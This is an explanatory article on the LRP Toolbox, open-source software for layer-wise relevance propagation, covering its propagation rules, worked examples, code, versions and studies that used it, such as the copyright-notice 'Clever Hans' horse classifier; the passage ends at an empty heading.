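# The LRP Toolbox: early open-source software for layer-wise relevance propagation

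## What does layer-wise relevance propagation compute, and why did it need its own software?

The LRP Toolbox is a free software package that shows which parts of an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, a neural network's prediction depended on. It implements a single method, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the network's output score backwards, layer by layer, until each input feature has a share of it. The result is usually a heatmap, in which the colour of each pixel represents its share. Lapuschkin, Binder and colleagues (2016) presented the package in *The LRP Toolbox for Artificial Neural Networks*, a five-page paper in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. They submitted it in December 2015, and it came out the following June.

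Two of the five authors, Sebastian Lapuschkin and Wojciech Samek, worked at the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute (HHI) in Berlin. Grégoire Montavon and Klaus-Robert Müller were at TU Berlin, and Alexander Binder was at the Singapore University of Technology and Design. Müller also had a post at Korea University. A year earlier, the same five and Frederick Klauschen had introduced the method in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015). The first author of that paper is Lapuschkin, who then published as Sebastian Bach. Fraunhofer HHI's list of Lapuschkin's publications has 2016 work under both names, which can confuse a literature search.

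### From the score back to the input

A neural network is a stack of layers, and each layer is a row of neurons. A neuron takes the numbers from the layer below, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant (the bias), and puts the sum through a simple non-linear function. The result is the neuron's activation. The commonest such function in image networks is the rectifier, or ReLU, which leaves positive sums alone and turns negative ones into zero. Training sets the weights and biases, and after that they stay fixed. For neuron $j$, fed by neurons $i$:

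$$z_{ij}=x_i w_{ij},\qquad z_j=\sum_i z_{ij}+b_j,\qquad x_j=g(z_j)$$

The last layer has one neuron per class, and LRP starts from the value of one of these neurons, the class score. In *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, Samek, Arras and colleagues take this score just before the softmax, the step that turns scores into probabilities. A user can also start from a class that the network did not predict, to see which parts of the picture support that class.

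Bach and colleagues defined LRP as a set of constraints, and left the algorithm open. The relevance of the output neuron is the score $f(x)$. Every neuron $j$ divides its relevance $R_j$ into messages $R_{i\leftarrow j}$ to the neurons that feed it. The messages from one neuron must add up to that neuron's relevance, and the relevance of a neuron lower down is the sum of the messages it receives. If both conditions hold at every neuron, every layer has the same total:

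$$f(x)=\dots=\sum_j R_j=\sum_i R_i=\dots=\sum_d R_d$$

*Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) compares the conservation of relevance in LRP to that of current in an electrical circuit, where what flows into a node also flows out. A feature's relevance is positive if it supports the class and negative if it counts against it.

Conservation alone does little to determine how relevance should be divided among the inputs, as Bach and colleagues showed with a counterexample. Dividing a linear classifier's score among its inputs in proportion to the absolute size of their contributions satisfies conservation, because the shares sum to the score. But every share then has the same sign as the score, so an input that counted against the prediction appears to support it. LRP therefore also needs a propagation rule to determine the shares.

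The basic rule pays each input neuron in proportion to what it contributed on the way up:

$$R_{i\leftarrow j}=\frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\,R_j$$

Its weak spot is the denominator. When positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, $z_j$ is close to zero and the messages can become arbitrarily large. The epsilon rule adds a small stabiliser $\varepsilon$ with the same sign as $z_j$ (counting zero as positive):

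$$R_{i\leftarrow j}=\frac{z_{ij}}{z_j+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\,R_j$$

The alpha-beta rule avoids the cancellation altogether by treating positive and negative contributions as separate pools:

$$R_{i\leftarrow j}=\left(\alpha\,\frac{z_{ij}^{+}}{z_j^{+}}-\beta\,\frac{z_{ij}^{-}}{z_j^{-}}\right)R_j,\qquad \alpha-\beta=1$$

Here $z_j^{+}$ is the sum of the positive contributions and $z_j^{-}$ the sum of the negative ones, each including the bias if it has that sign. (The 2015 paper writes the same rule with a plus sign between the two terms and requires $\alpha+\beta=1$, so its $\beta$ is the negative of the one in most later papers.) The two common settings are $\alpha=2,\beta=1$, which allows negative relevance, and $\alpha=1,\beta=0$, which ignores negative contributions. Montavon and colleagues reported that $\alpha=2,\beta=1$ worked well on CaffeNet, a fairly shallow image network,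 and that $\alpha=1,\beta=0$ was more stable on the deeper GoogleNet.

### A network small enough to do by hand

A small example network has two inputs, with values 2 and 1, and two ReLU neurons without biases. The first neuron has weights 1 and −1, so its value is 2 − 1 = 1. The second has weights 1 and 1, so its value is 2 + 1 = 3. The output neuron weights them by 2 and 1, which gives a score of 2 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 5.

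In the backward pass, the two neurons receive relevances of 2 and 3, the amounts they contributed to the score. The basic rule then divides each neuron's relevance between the inputs in proportion to their contributions to its value. The first neuron's value of 1 came from contributions of 2 and −1, so its relevance of 2 is split into messages of 4 and −2. The second neuron's value of 3 came from contributions of 2 and 1, so its messages are 2 and 1. The first input therefore receives 4 + 2 = 6 and the second receives −2 + 1 = −1, which still add up to 5.

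The table gives the outcome when only the rule in the lower layer changes.

| Rule in the lower layer | First input | Second input | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 6 | −1 | 5 |
| Alpha-beta, α = 1, β = 0 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Epsilon, ε = 1 | 3.5 | −0.25 | 3.25 |
| Alpha-beta, α = 2, β = 1 | 8 | 0 | 8 |

The first two rows both conserve the score exactly, but they differ on whether the second input counted for or against the prediction. Deleting inputs doesn't settle the question. Setting the second input to zero raises the score from 5 to 6, so that input was lowering the score by 1, which matches the basic rule. Setting the first input to zero lowers the score to 1, a loss of 4, which matches the alpha-beta rule. Neither rule is simply the correct one, and a heatmap means little unless its maker states which rule produced it.

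### Where conservation fails

Lapuschkin and colleagues wrote in the toolbox paper that "no relevance is lost or gained in between layers of computation". This is a fair description of the aim, but it overstates what the rules do, as the lower half of the table shows.

With ε = 1, far larger than any value used in practice, the stabiliser absorbs 1.75 of the 5 units of relevance. The first neuron, whose contributions of 2 and −1 largely cancelled, loses half its relevance, while the second loses only a quarter. This is more or less the intention, because damping neurons with weak or contradictory evidence makes heatmaps cleaner. A very large ε would absorb nearly all the relevance.

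Biases absorb relevance as well. If the second neuron has a bias of 1, its value is 4 and the score is 6. Under the basic rule the inputs still receive 6 and −1, which add up to 5, and the bias absorbs the remaining 1. With a bias of −1, the score is 4, but the inputs' relevance still sums to 5. The founding paper gives formulas for both leaks and suggests spreading the bias's share over the input neurons where an exact sum matters.

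The last row fails for a different reason. Setting α = 2, β = 1 doubles the positive pool and subtracts the surplus through the negative pool. The first neuron has contributions of both signs, so its messages are 4 and −2, which sum to its original 2 units. The second neuron has no negative contributions, so nothing is subtracted and its 3 units become 6. Both contributions in the top layer are also positive, so applying the rule there too would turn a score of 5 into input relevances that sum to 16. The condition $\alpha-\beta=1$ therefore guarantees conservation only where a neuron receives contributions of both signs, unless the software handles the one-sided case separately.

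Leaks of relevance probably matter little to a user who only wants to see where a network's evidence lies, since the heatmap's colours depend on the relative size of the values. They matter more when claiming that some region accounts for 40 per cent of the score, so anyone making such a claim should check that the relevance values add up to the score.

### Does relevance track what the network uses?

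Shares that add up can still be wrong. Bach and colleagues tested theirs on handwritten digits from MNIST, with pixel values running from −1 for white to 1 for black so that blank space could also count as evidence. For a handwritten 4, the blank space at the top contributed a good deal to the network's score for "4" and counted against "9", which would need a stroke there to close the loop.

They then flipped pixels from black to white or the reverse, in order of relevance, and tracked how the prediction changed. Flipping the most relevant pixels first made the score for the correct class fall sharply, while flipping pixels with relevance near zero barely changed it at first. When they flipped the most relevant blank pixels around a 3, the network began to classify it as an 8. This is decent evidence that the relevance scores reflect the network's own computation and not merely a human's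 idea of a digit. But digits are an easy case, and the researchers conceded that digits favour their method somewhat. They also applied LRP, without any retraining, to a much larger pre-trained network that came with Caffe, a C++ deep learning framework.

### How this differs from a gradient map

The obvious alternative in 2015 was the sensitivity map, which scores each input by the gradient (how much the output would change if that input changed slightly), usually squared. In the small network above, the gradient is 3 for the first input and −1 for the second, so the map shows 9 and 1, which are not shares of the score of 5. If the second input is set to zero, the gradient stays the same and the map still gives that input a 1, whereas the basic rule gives it 0 because it contributes nothing to the score.

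According to Montavon and colleagues, a sensitivity map for a car detector shows "what makes this image more/less a car", while LRP aims to show what makes it a car in the first place. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2016) includes a photograph of a scooter for which the sensitivity map highlights stretches of empty street. The gradient measures how changes to the image would affect the score, so it highlights the street because painting something like a motorbike there would raise the score, even though the empty street is not evidence for a scooter.

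The basic rule is closer to the gradient than this suggests. Multiplying the gradient in the example by the input values, 3 × 2 and −1 × 1, gives 6 and −1, exactly the basic rule's result. Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP*, note that the basic rule is identical to gradient times input in ReLU networks, and that the epsilon rule is highly similar. Both rules therefore have the same problem as gradients in deep networks, which vary so much from one input to the next that the heatmap becomes speckled. The basic rule alone would not have required a toolbox, since a gradient and one multiplication are enough to compute it in these networks. The case for special software rests on the other rules and on the later practice of mixing rules within one network.

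### Why the frameworks were not enough

A deep learning framework has to compute gradients, because training depends on them. Every type of layer in it comes with a forward function, for activations, and a backward function, for derivatives. LRP needs a different backward function. Montavon and colleagues broke the rule with α = 1, β = 0 into four steps for each layer:

1. Run the layer forwards with its negative weights and its bias set to zero.
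2. Divide the relevance coming from above by the result.
3. Send the quotients back through the same altered weights.
4. Multiply by the layer's input activations.

In the lower layer of the example, step 1 gives 2 and 3. The relevances are also 2 and 3, so dividing them by these values gives 1 and 1. Sending those back gives 2 and 1, and multiplying by the inputs 2 and 1 gives 4 and 1, as in the table. Steps 1 and 3 can use the framework's fast routines. But the code has to stop at every layer, access the activations and weights, and alter the weights before continuing, none of which happens in a single call for the gradient of the output.

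The four steps also do not cover every layer. A max-pooling layer keeps only the largest of a group of activations and has no weights for dividing up the relevance. Bach and colleagues assigned all the relevance to the largest activation, while Montavon and colleagues preferred to divide it in proportion to the activations. For layers that rescale activations relative to their neighbours, a programmer could skip the layer in the backward pass or approximate it with a linear expansion, and the choice affects the heatmap. The first layer has its own rules because pixel values can be negative, while ReLU activations cannot.

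LRP is harder to implement than gradient methods. As Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2021) explain in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, it requires a network with a standard sequence of layers and explicit access to each of them, whereas gradient methods can use automatic differentiation. But LRP was much faster than two alternatives they tested. On VGG-16, a 16-layer image network, their LRP code produced about 204 explanations a second, compared with 5.8 for Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path of inputs, and 2.4 for a method that covers up the image patch by patch.

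In 2015, researchers who wanted to use LRP had to write these backward rules themselves because the available frameworks did not include them. For Caffe, that meant changing the C++ source, and Lapuschkin and colleagues did this to a copy of the code from 3 October 2015. They added separate Matlab and Python versions for people who wanted to read and change the rules. Since the method's constraints allow many rules, they expected users to try their own, and they doubted that many scientists would do so in C++.

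## What did the toolbox contain, and how did a user run it?

The LRP Toolbox came in three versions. The Caffe version explained large image networks that other people had already trained. The Matlab and Python versions were themselves small neural network libraries, which Lapuschkin and colleagues described as a "playing field" for learning the method. They chose Matlab and Python because many undergraduates learn them. These two versions also needed fewer external libraries than the Caffe version, which helped users who didn't fully control the packages on their machines.

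### A run in Caffe

Caffe's Model Zoo, a public collection of trained networks, made up for the drawback of working in C++. The toolbox's modified copy of Caffe worked without further changes on the BVLC reference network (CaffeNet), GoogLeNet and the VGG CNN models, a 2014 family older and shallower than VGG-16.

After compiling the code, a user prepared two text files. The configuration file held the settings, which the manual explained. The other file listed the images, one per line, each with the number of the class to explain. A line such as `cat.jpg 282` asked for a heatmap of class 282. The user then ran the demonstration program with the two files and a path prefix:

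```
./lrp_demo ./config_sequential.txt ./testfilelist.txt ./
```

For each image, the program ran the network forward, took the score of the listed class, passed it back through the modified layers and saved a heatmap. The user did not have to write code or retrain the network, so the program could also explain networks from finished projects.

The toolbox later covered some rival methods too. Its README, *LRP Toolbox*, by Lapuschkin, Binder and colleagues, lists sensitivity maps, deconvolution and parts of deep Taylor decomposition. Deconvolution sends a neuron's activation back through the network's filters to show which pattern in the image activated the neuron. Deep Taylor decomposition derives propagation rules by approximating each neuron with a linear function; one of these is the alpha-beta rule with α = 1, β = 0. Guided backpropagation, a gradient method that discards negative values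 on the way back, was added later. A researcher could therefore compare several kinds of heatmap on one network without changing software.

### Readable code in Matlab and Python

DeepImportance, a 2020 method for testing deep learning systems, comes with a lightly altered copy of the toolbox's Python code, which shows how the code works. Each type of layer is a class with a forward function and a relevance function. For a fully connected layer with weights W and biases B, they amount to this:

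```
forward(X):
    Y = X · W + B
    store X and Y
    return Y

relevance(R):
    Z = every input times each of its weights
    Q = R / (Y + a tiny stabiliser)
    return, for every input, the sum of Z × Q over all outputs
```

In the earlier small network, the lower layer stores X = (2, 1) and Y = (1, 3). When relevances of 2 and 3 arrive from the layer above, Q is (2, 1). Multiplying each input's contributions by the matching values in Q and adding the products for that input gives relevances of 6 and −1, the same as the basic rule.

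A container object holds the layers in order. It calls their forward functions from first to last and their relevance functions from last to first. ReLU and tanh layers return the relevance unchanged. A max-pooling layer follows the founding paper and splits the relevance equally if there is a tie. A sum-pooling layer divides the relevance in proportion to the activations. If a user wants several heatmaps for one image, the forward function can also store the individual contributions, which slows the forward pass but speeds up every later backward pass.

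The toolbox implements many rules twice, in a fast version and in a slower one that keeps every operation in one place for the reader. Comments give the number of the matching equation in the founding paper. To add a rule, a user could copy one of these functions and change a line or two.

The Python code has no special case for neurons without negative contributions, so the heatmap values may not add up to the score when α = 2 and β = 1.

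The demos used handwritten digits from MNIST. The one for convolutional networks loads a trained LeNet-5, a small classic network with 99.23 per cent accuracy on the test set, and removes its softmax layer. It then sets every output except that of the predicted class to zero and runs the epsilon rule with ε = 1. It saves the digit and its heatmap side by side in one image, and the raw relevance values in a second file. Because ε is an absolute number, its effect depends on how large a network's values are. An ε of 1 is drastic when neurons have values of 1 and 3, as in the small example network. The shortest demo needs only eight lines after its imports. Fraunhofer HHI and TU Berlin also offered browser demos on the project's website, which required no installation and covered digits drawn with the mouse, photographs and text.

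The Matlab and Python versions shared a plain text format for networks. A fully connected layer takes three lines: its name and size, its weights, and its biases. A ReLU layer is the single word `Rect`. The Python version could also save networks in pickle, Python's own binary format. Images and heatmaps could be stored as plain text, Matlab's .mat files or NumPy's .npy files.

### Relevance across a renormalization layer

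The BVLC reference network and GoogLeNet both contain local renormalization layers, which scale a neuron's activation down when its neighbours are also active. For neuron $k$ and a group of neurons $x_1,\dots,x_n$ that includes it, the output is

$$y_k=\frac{x_k}{\left(1+b\sum_{i} x_i^2\right)^c}$$

with constants $b$ and $c$. This is not a weighted sum, so the ordinary propagation rules do not apply. Skipping the layer in the backward pass hands all of the relevance to neuron $k$. Binder, Montavon and colleagues (2016), in *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Neural Networks with Local Renormalization Layers*, proposed giving the neighbours a share as well.

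They used a Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a chosen point by its value there plus its slope times the distance. An obvious point to choose is an input where only neuron $k$ is active. But there the slope with respect to every neighbour is zero, so the neighbours would again receive nothing. Binder and colleagues therefore took the slopes at the actual input and arrived at

$$y_k\approx\frac{x_k}{(1+b\,x_k^2)^c}-2bc\sum_{j\neq k}\frac{x_k x_j^2}{\left(1+b\sum_i x_i^2\right)^{c+1}}$$

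The first term determines the share of neuron $k$, and each term of the sum determines the share of one neighbour. Suppose $b=c=1$ and neuron $k$ and its only neighbour both have the value 1. The approximation gives 1/2 for the neuron and −2/9 for the neighbour, which total about 0.28, while the true output is 1/3. The shares are 1.8 and −0.8 when scaled to add to one. The neighbour's share is negative because its activity reduced the output.

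To test whether this improved heatmaps, Binder and colleagues replaced pixels with random colours, most relevant first, and measured the area under the curve of the falling class score. A smaller area means the heatmap ranked the important pixels higher. On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs, the Taylor treatment reduced the area from 37.10 to 35.47 with the epsilon rule (ε = 0.01) and from 56.13 to 53.82 with the alpha-beta rule (α = 2, β = 1). They repeated the test on 5,000 test images each from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and MIT Places, a collection of scenes. With ε = 1, the best of the five settings they tried, the area shrank by 35.84 on ImageNet and 33.13 on Places. With ε = 100 it grew on both, and with the alpha-beta rule it hardly changed. So the treatment of these layers matters a lot to a user of the epsilon rule with a small or moderate ε, but very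 little with the alpha-beta rule.

It is unclear whether the toolbox did this, because Binder and colleagues do not mention the toolbox and the toolbox paper does not mention renormalization. The Caffe program worked on two networks that contain renormalization layers, so it must have handled them somehow, but neither paper describes how. The Python code has no renormalization layer.

### What later versions added

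When the toolbox paper came out, the Matlab and Python versions handled only fully connected networks. Version 1.2.0 added convolutional networks with sum- and max-pooling; the Python scripts for them are dated October and November 2016. This version also introduced two rules that don't depend on the input values. The flat rule divides a neuron's relevance equally among its inputs, and the w-squared rule divides it in proportion to the squared weights. Both are useful at the input layer, because the basic rule assigns no relevance to a pixel with a value of zero, even in the middle of an important region.

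The most important change in 1.2.0 was probably the option to set the rule for each layer separately. In Python, one line gave every layer the alpha-beta rule with α = 1, and a second line switched the first layer to the w-squared or flat rule.

Version 1.3.0 moved the Python code to Python 3 and let it run on a graphics processor if the user installed CuPy, a GPU counterpart of NumPy. It also added a recipe for a Singularity image for Caffe, a container that packages a program with the libraries it needs. A number called the formula type determines which rules the Caffe program uses, and version 1.3.0 added types 100, 102 and 104 as the recommended choices. Version 1.3.1 made only small fixes.

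### Does mixing rules give better heatmaps?

The recommended types reflect LRP users' habit, developed by looking at heatmaps, of using different rules in different parts of the network. Such an assignment of rules to layers is called a composite. The usual composite uses the epsilon or basic rule in the fully connected layers near the output, the alpha-beta rule in the convolutional layers, and often the flat rule at the input. Kohlbrenner and colleagues were the first to measure whether this habit was a good one, though they do not refer to the toolbox's formula types.

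They compared heatmaps with the boxes that human annotators had drawn around objects, measuring the share of all positive relevance that fell inside the box. Larger boxes tend to contain more relevance because of their size, so they also divided the share by the fraction of the image that the box covers. A heatmap that spreads relevance evenly over the image then scores 1, and higher scores are better.

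The first network was a CaffeNet trained on Pascal VOC 2012, a set of photographs that often show several kinds of object. The researchers ran it on about 10,000 images from the 2007 edition, which gave roughly 15,000 image-class pairs, and made the heatmaps with the LRP Toolbox. The second network was VGG-16. They ran it on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images and used iNNvestigate, a later package, to make the heatmaps. The table shows part of their results.

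| Rules | CaffeNet, weighted by box size | VGG-16, weighted by box size | VGG-16, unweighted share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composite, α = 2, flat rule at the input | 2.716 | 1.902 | 0.714 |
| Composite, α = 1 | 2.664 | 1.704 | 0.690 |
| Basic rule throughout | 2.128 | 1.347 | 0.632 |
| Alpha-beta throughout, α = 2 | 1.843 | 1.702 | 0.706 |
| Alpha-beta throughout, α = 1 | 1.486 | 1.609 | 0.699 |
| Guided backpropagation | 1.943 | 1.640 | 0.710 |
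| Even spread | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.547 |

On CaffeNet, all four composites that Kohlbrenner and colleagues tried beat every single-rule heatmap by a wide margin. The evidence for composites is much weaker on VGG-16, where the best one still leads but the one with α = 1 is level with plain alpha-beta at α = 2. Without the weighting, three of the four composites fall behind both alpha-beta settings and guided backpropagation. The researchers' claim that composites clearly and consistently outperform the other methods holds mainly for small objects. They note that all the methods converge once the object fills more than half of the picture.

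The ranking of the single rules also depends on the network. The basic rule beats alpha-beta on CaffeNet but comes last on VGG-16. Kohlbrenner and colleagues attribute this to noisy gradients, since CaffeNet has 13 layers and VGG-16 has 21. Alpha-beta tends to highlight every object in the picture, whichever class the user asks about, and this hurts its results more on Pascal VOC. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, the single-rule heatmaps for "tiger cat" and "Bernese mountain dog" looked much the same, while composites that didn't use alpha-beta in the upper layers separated the two animals. Among the single-rule heatmaps, α = 2 did better than α = 1 on both networks, although Montavon and colleagues had found α = 1 more stable on the deep GoogleNet.

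All of this assumes that the networks rely on the object. If a network recognises ships by the water around them, an accurate heatmap will highlight the water and score poorly. Kohlbrenner and colleagues tested the assumption by covering either the object or everything else. Covering the object lowered the class score consistently more than covering the rest, especially for small objects. This reasonably supports the assumption for the average image, but some classes may still depend on their background.

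### Hardware, conversion and licence

The Caffe version was hard to install and ran only on the CPU, even after the Python code could use a graphics processor. Its installation script targeted Ubuntu 14.04 or newer, and Lapuschkin and colleagues advised users to at least skim the script before running it. The Singularity recipe made installation easier, but only for people who already worked with containers.

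Users first had to convert networks from any other framework. The DeepImportance developers, whose networks were in Keras (a Python interface to TensorFlow), wrote their own converter to the toolbox's text format. The format records the size and step width of a convolution's filters but not its padding, the border of extra pixels that many networks add before filtering, so DeepImportance hard-coded an optional two-pixel border for LeNet models into the convolution code. A user who overlooked a detail like this would get a heatmap for a network that differed from the original.

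A 2017 article by Samek and co-workers lists TensorFlow among the frameworks the toolbox supported. This is probably a mistake or a reference to separate code, because the README lists only Matlab, Python and Caffe. The DeepImportance developers would also have had little need for their converter if the toolbox could read TensorFlow networks.

The source code is under the two-clause BSD licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell it as long as they keep the copyright notice. The licence covers copyright but does not explicitly grant patent rights. The documentation for LXT, a later LRP library, includes a notice that LRP itself is patented, so a company planning a commercial product should not assume that the BSD licence gives it all the rights it needs.

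## What did researchers use the toolbox to find out?

The best-known discovery connected with the toolbox is that an image classifier recognised horses by a copyright notice. Lapuschkin, Binder and colleagues (2016), in *Analyzing Classifiers*, compared two models on the 20 classes of Pascal VOC 2007. One was CaffeNet, a neural network pre-trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on Pascal VOC 2012. The other, which relied on the copyright notice, was a Fisher vector classifier, an older, non-neural type of model that deep networks were replacing. It describes the edges in small patches all over the picture, records how the patches deviate from 256 typical patterns, and feeds the resulting long list of numbers to a linear classifier.

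The researchers had to extend LRP before it could explain this second model. They divided the classifier's score among the numbers in the list, passed those shares to the patches with the epsilon rule, and spread each patch's relevance evenly over its pixels. The heatmaps are coarser than those for a network, but sharp enough to show which corner of a picture matters.

### The copyright notice

The two models recognized horses almost equally well. The table gives their average precision, which is high when a model ranks the pictures that contain the object above those that don't. It also gives a context ratio, which is the average positive relevance per pixel outside the boxes that annotators drew around the objects, divided by the average inside. A ratio of 1 means that pixels outside the boxes have as much positive relevance, on average, as pixels inside.

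| Class | Precision, Fisher vector | Precision, CaffeNet | Context ratio, Fisher vector | Context ratio, CaffeNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse | 80.45 | 81.60 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Boat | 70.88 | 77.20 | 1.08 | 0.28 |
| Aeroplane | 79.08 | 88.08 | 0.70 | 0.09 |
| Sheep | 49.58 | 74.04 | 0.25 | 0.13 |

In the boat figures, LRP assigned most of the relevance to the water at the bottom of the picture for the Fisher vector model, and to the boat for CaffeNet.

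For horses, the Fisher vector heatmaps concentrated on the bottom left corner, where some of the photographs had a small copyright notice. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) reported in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* that about a fifth of the horse pictures had the notice. To test whether the model relied on it, they edited the pictures. When they removed the notice from a horse photograph, the Fisher vector model no longer recognised the horse, while CaffeNet's output barely changed. When they pasted the notice onto a picture of a sports car on a meadow, the Fisher vector model classified the car as a horse.

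The researchers called this Clever Hans behaviour, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions. The benchmark had been in use for years, and apparently nobody had spotted the notices. The model's design is partly responsible. It computes a separate list of numbers for each of eight areas of the picture, so the linear classifier can put a large weight on whatever usually appears in one area.

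Someone had to look at individual heatmaps to find the problem. The context ratio would not have exposed it, since seven of the 20 classes had a higher ratio than horses under the Fisher vector model. The ratio for horses was probably not higher because the notice is small and most horse pictures lack it.

It is only partly clear how much of this work used the toolbox. The 2016 paper doesn't mention it, but the paper also compares three ImageNet networks of kinds that the toolbox's Caffe version could load. The 2019 paper's code statement refers readers to the toolbox for LRP. The Fisher vector classifier came from a separate package, and its heatmaps probably needed code beyond the toolbox's neural network layers.

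### Sorting heatmaps automatically

Nobody can look through thousands of heatmaps with care, so the 2019 paper introduced spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which groups similar heatmaps and leaves a person to inspect the groups. After computing heatmaps for all pictures of one class, the researchers shrank each to a grid of 20 by 20 values and linked it to its nearest neighbours, the heatmaps most like it. The links form a matrix $W$, in which $w_{ij}$ is 1 if heatmaps $i$ and $j$ are linked and 0 if they are not. With $D$ as the diagonal matrix that holds each heatmap's number of links, the graph Laplacian is

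$$L=D-W$$

The number of zero eigenvalues of $L$ equals the number of groups with no links between them. Four heatmaps that form two separate pairs give the eigenvalues 0, 0, 2 and 2. Real groups are rarely so separate. If a weak link of 0.1 joins the two pairs, the eigenvalues become 0, 0.095, 2 and 2.105, and the jump after the second one still indicates two groups. SpRAy looks for this jump, the eigengap. (The researchers used a normalised version of $L$, so that they could compare classes of different sizes.)

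For the Fisher vector model's horse heatmaps, the gaps came after the third and fourth eigenvalues. The four groups were horses with riders, notices in upright pictures, notices in wide pictures, and wooden show-jumping hurdles. CaffeNet's heatmaps for the same pictures formed a single group. The pictures themselves also formed a single group, so grouping them without heatmaps would not have revealed the notice.

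SpRAy also found a new pattern in the neural network's heatmaps for aeroplanes. CaffeNet needs square inputs, so the researchers had padded the pictures by repeating the border pixels. Around aeroplanes this produces smooth blue strips, and one group of heatmaps had its relevance there. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output. The researchers had already inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by eye without noticing this, so it is better evidence for SpRAy than its success with horses, where they knew what to look for.

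Heatmaps can reveal differences between models that ordinary statistics miss. Both models recognised horses more reliably in pictures with hurdles, but according to the heatmaps, only the Fisher vector model used the hurdles. CaffeNet's relevance fell on the horse, which photographers tend to capture from the front in mid-jump.

Anders, Neumann and colleagues (2026), in *Software for dataset-wide XAI*, recreated the horse finding with three newer packages, Zennit, CoRelAy and ViRelAy. In a two-dimensional map of the heatmaps, birds formed one even cloud, while horses formed several small clusters off to the side, each with a slightly different copyright notice. They give no figures for this. ViRelAy's guide to the same exercise, *Analyzing Machine Learning Classifiers and Datasets*, adds that automatic clustering with k-means was not much help here and that the user should look for outlying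 clusters in the map by eye. The recreation confirms that the pattern is in the data and the classifier, but it doesn't show that software would have flagged it without a person looking for it.

Anders and colleagues also ran a controlled test in which they trained networks to tell two CIFAR-10 classes apart, with a grey box of two by two pixels in the corner of half the training pictures of one class. At test time they put the box on every picture of the other class. All the networks trained with the box then did worse than networks trained without it, so they had learned to use it. SpRAy's clusters were considerably easier to separate for these networks in only some of the ten pairs of classes. The absence of clearly separated clusters is therefore weak evidence that a model has no such shortcut.

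### Pinball without flippers

The 2019 paper also covers networks that play Atari games, which take the screen as input and output the expected reward of each action. One network scored far above human players at Pinball. Throughout the game, its heatmaps highlighted a few high-scoring switches but not the flippers. The researchers watched the matching stretches of play and found that the network never used the flippers. It nudged the table so that the ball passed back and forth over a switch indefinitely, without triggering the tilt penalty that would stop a player at a real machine.

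Researchers measured how relevance shifted as a network learned to play Breakout, in which a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. They saved the network after each of 200 training epochs, repeated the training six times, and computed heatmaps for the same recorded frames with every saved network. Relevance rose first on the ball and a few epochs later on the paddle. After about 40 to 50 epochs, it began to rise on the gaps at the sides of the wall, through which a good player sends the ball to bounce behind the bricks. A smaller network that never learned to use these gaps showed no such rise. Sensitivity maps put no weight on the gaps at any stage of training.

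Using the same frames for every network is a sensible control, since an early network would never have reached a tunnel by itself. But the relevance curves mostly confirm what was already clear from the play, and anyone who watches the Pinball game can see the trick. The heatmaps helped by showing the researchers which stretches to watch.

### Faces and voices

In *Understanding and Comparing Deep Neural Networks for Age and Gender Classification*, Lapuschkin, Müller and colleagues (2017) report using a development branch of the toolbox's Caffe version. They used the Adience benchmark, which contains 26,580 photographs of 2,284 people and labels each face as male or female and with one of eight age groups. They trained four networks, some starting from random weights and others from weights already trained on other pictures. To make the heatmaps, they combined the epsilon rule with ε = 0.01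 in the fully connected layers and the alpha-beta rule with α = 2 in the convolutional layers, and spread relevance evenly in some of the lowest layers.

All the networks identified women mainly by the hairline and eyes and men by the lower half of the face. When trained from random weights, GoogleNet relied on isolated features, such as eyebrows and lips for women and the nose, chin and uncovered ears for men. After pre-training on ImageNet, it used larger parts of the face.

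This is based on a handful of heatmaps, which is thin evidence, but a separate experiment in the paper bears on it. Adience comes in two versions, one with faces only rotated upright and one with faces warped towards a standard layout. A network that depends on a few isolated details should lose more accuracy when tested on the version it wasn't trained on. The table gives GoogleNet's accuracy on gender, in per cent.

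| Training pictures | Starting weights | Same version at test | Other version at test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warped | Random | 87.9 | 83.5 |
| Warped | ImageNet | 91.0 | 89.6 |
| Rotated | Random | 88.9 | 86.0 |
| Rotated | ImageNet | 91.6 | 90.0 |

Pre-training cut the loss from 4.4 points to 1.4 for networks trained on warped faces and from 2.9 to 1.6 for the others. This is consistent with the heatmaps, though pre-training could also make a network more robust for reasons unrelated to how much of the face it uses. For age, a VGG-16 pre-trained on faces reached 62.8 per cent, against 56.5 for one pre-trained on ImageNet. The ImageNet network's heatmaps more often highlighted clothing and background.

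In *Interpreting and Explaining Deep Neural Networks for Classification of Audio Signals*, Becker, Ackermann and colleagues (2018) used a heatmap to predict how a network would fail. They recorded 60 people saying each digit from zero to nine 50 times, which gave 30,000 recordings. They note that the toolbox contains the version of LRP they used. One network received spectrograms, pictures of how strong each frequency is over time. It was an AlexNet without the normalization layers, which also avoided the problem of passing relevance through them. Trained on recordings of 12 women and 12 men, it identified a speaker's gender with 95.87 per cent accuracy.

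Most of the relevance lay in the low frequencies, so Becker and colleagues guessed that the network used the pitch of the voice and its first overtones. They stretched or squeezed the frequency axis by a factor of about 1.5, giving men's recordings roughly the pitch of women's and vice versa. Accuracy fell to 20.3 per cent, below the 50 per cent expected by chance, so the network was now assigning most speakers to the opposite gender.

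This evidence is about as convincing as such studies get, because the researchers derived a hypothesis from the heatmaps and then tested it by altering the input. The test does not isolate pitch completely, since rescaling the frequency axis also moves the resonances of the vocal tract, which differ between men and women too. The heatmaps for digits were harder to interpret, because they differed from digit to digit but Becker and colleagues could not connect them to speech sounds.

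### Who actually ran it?

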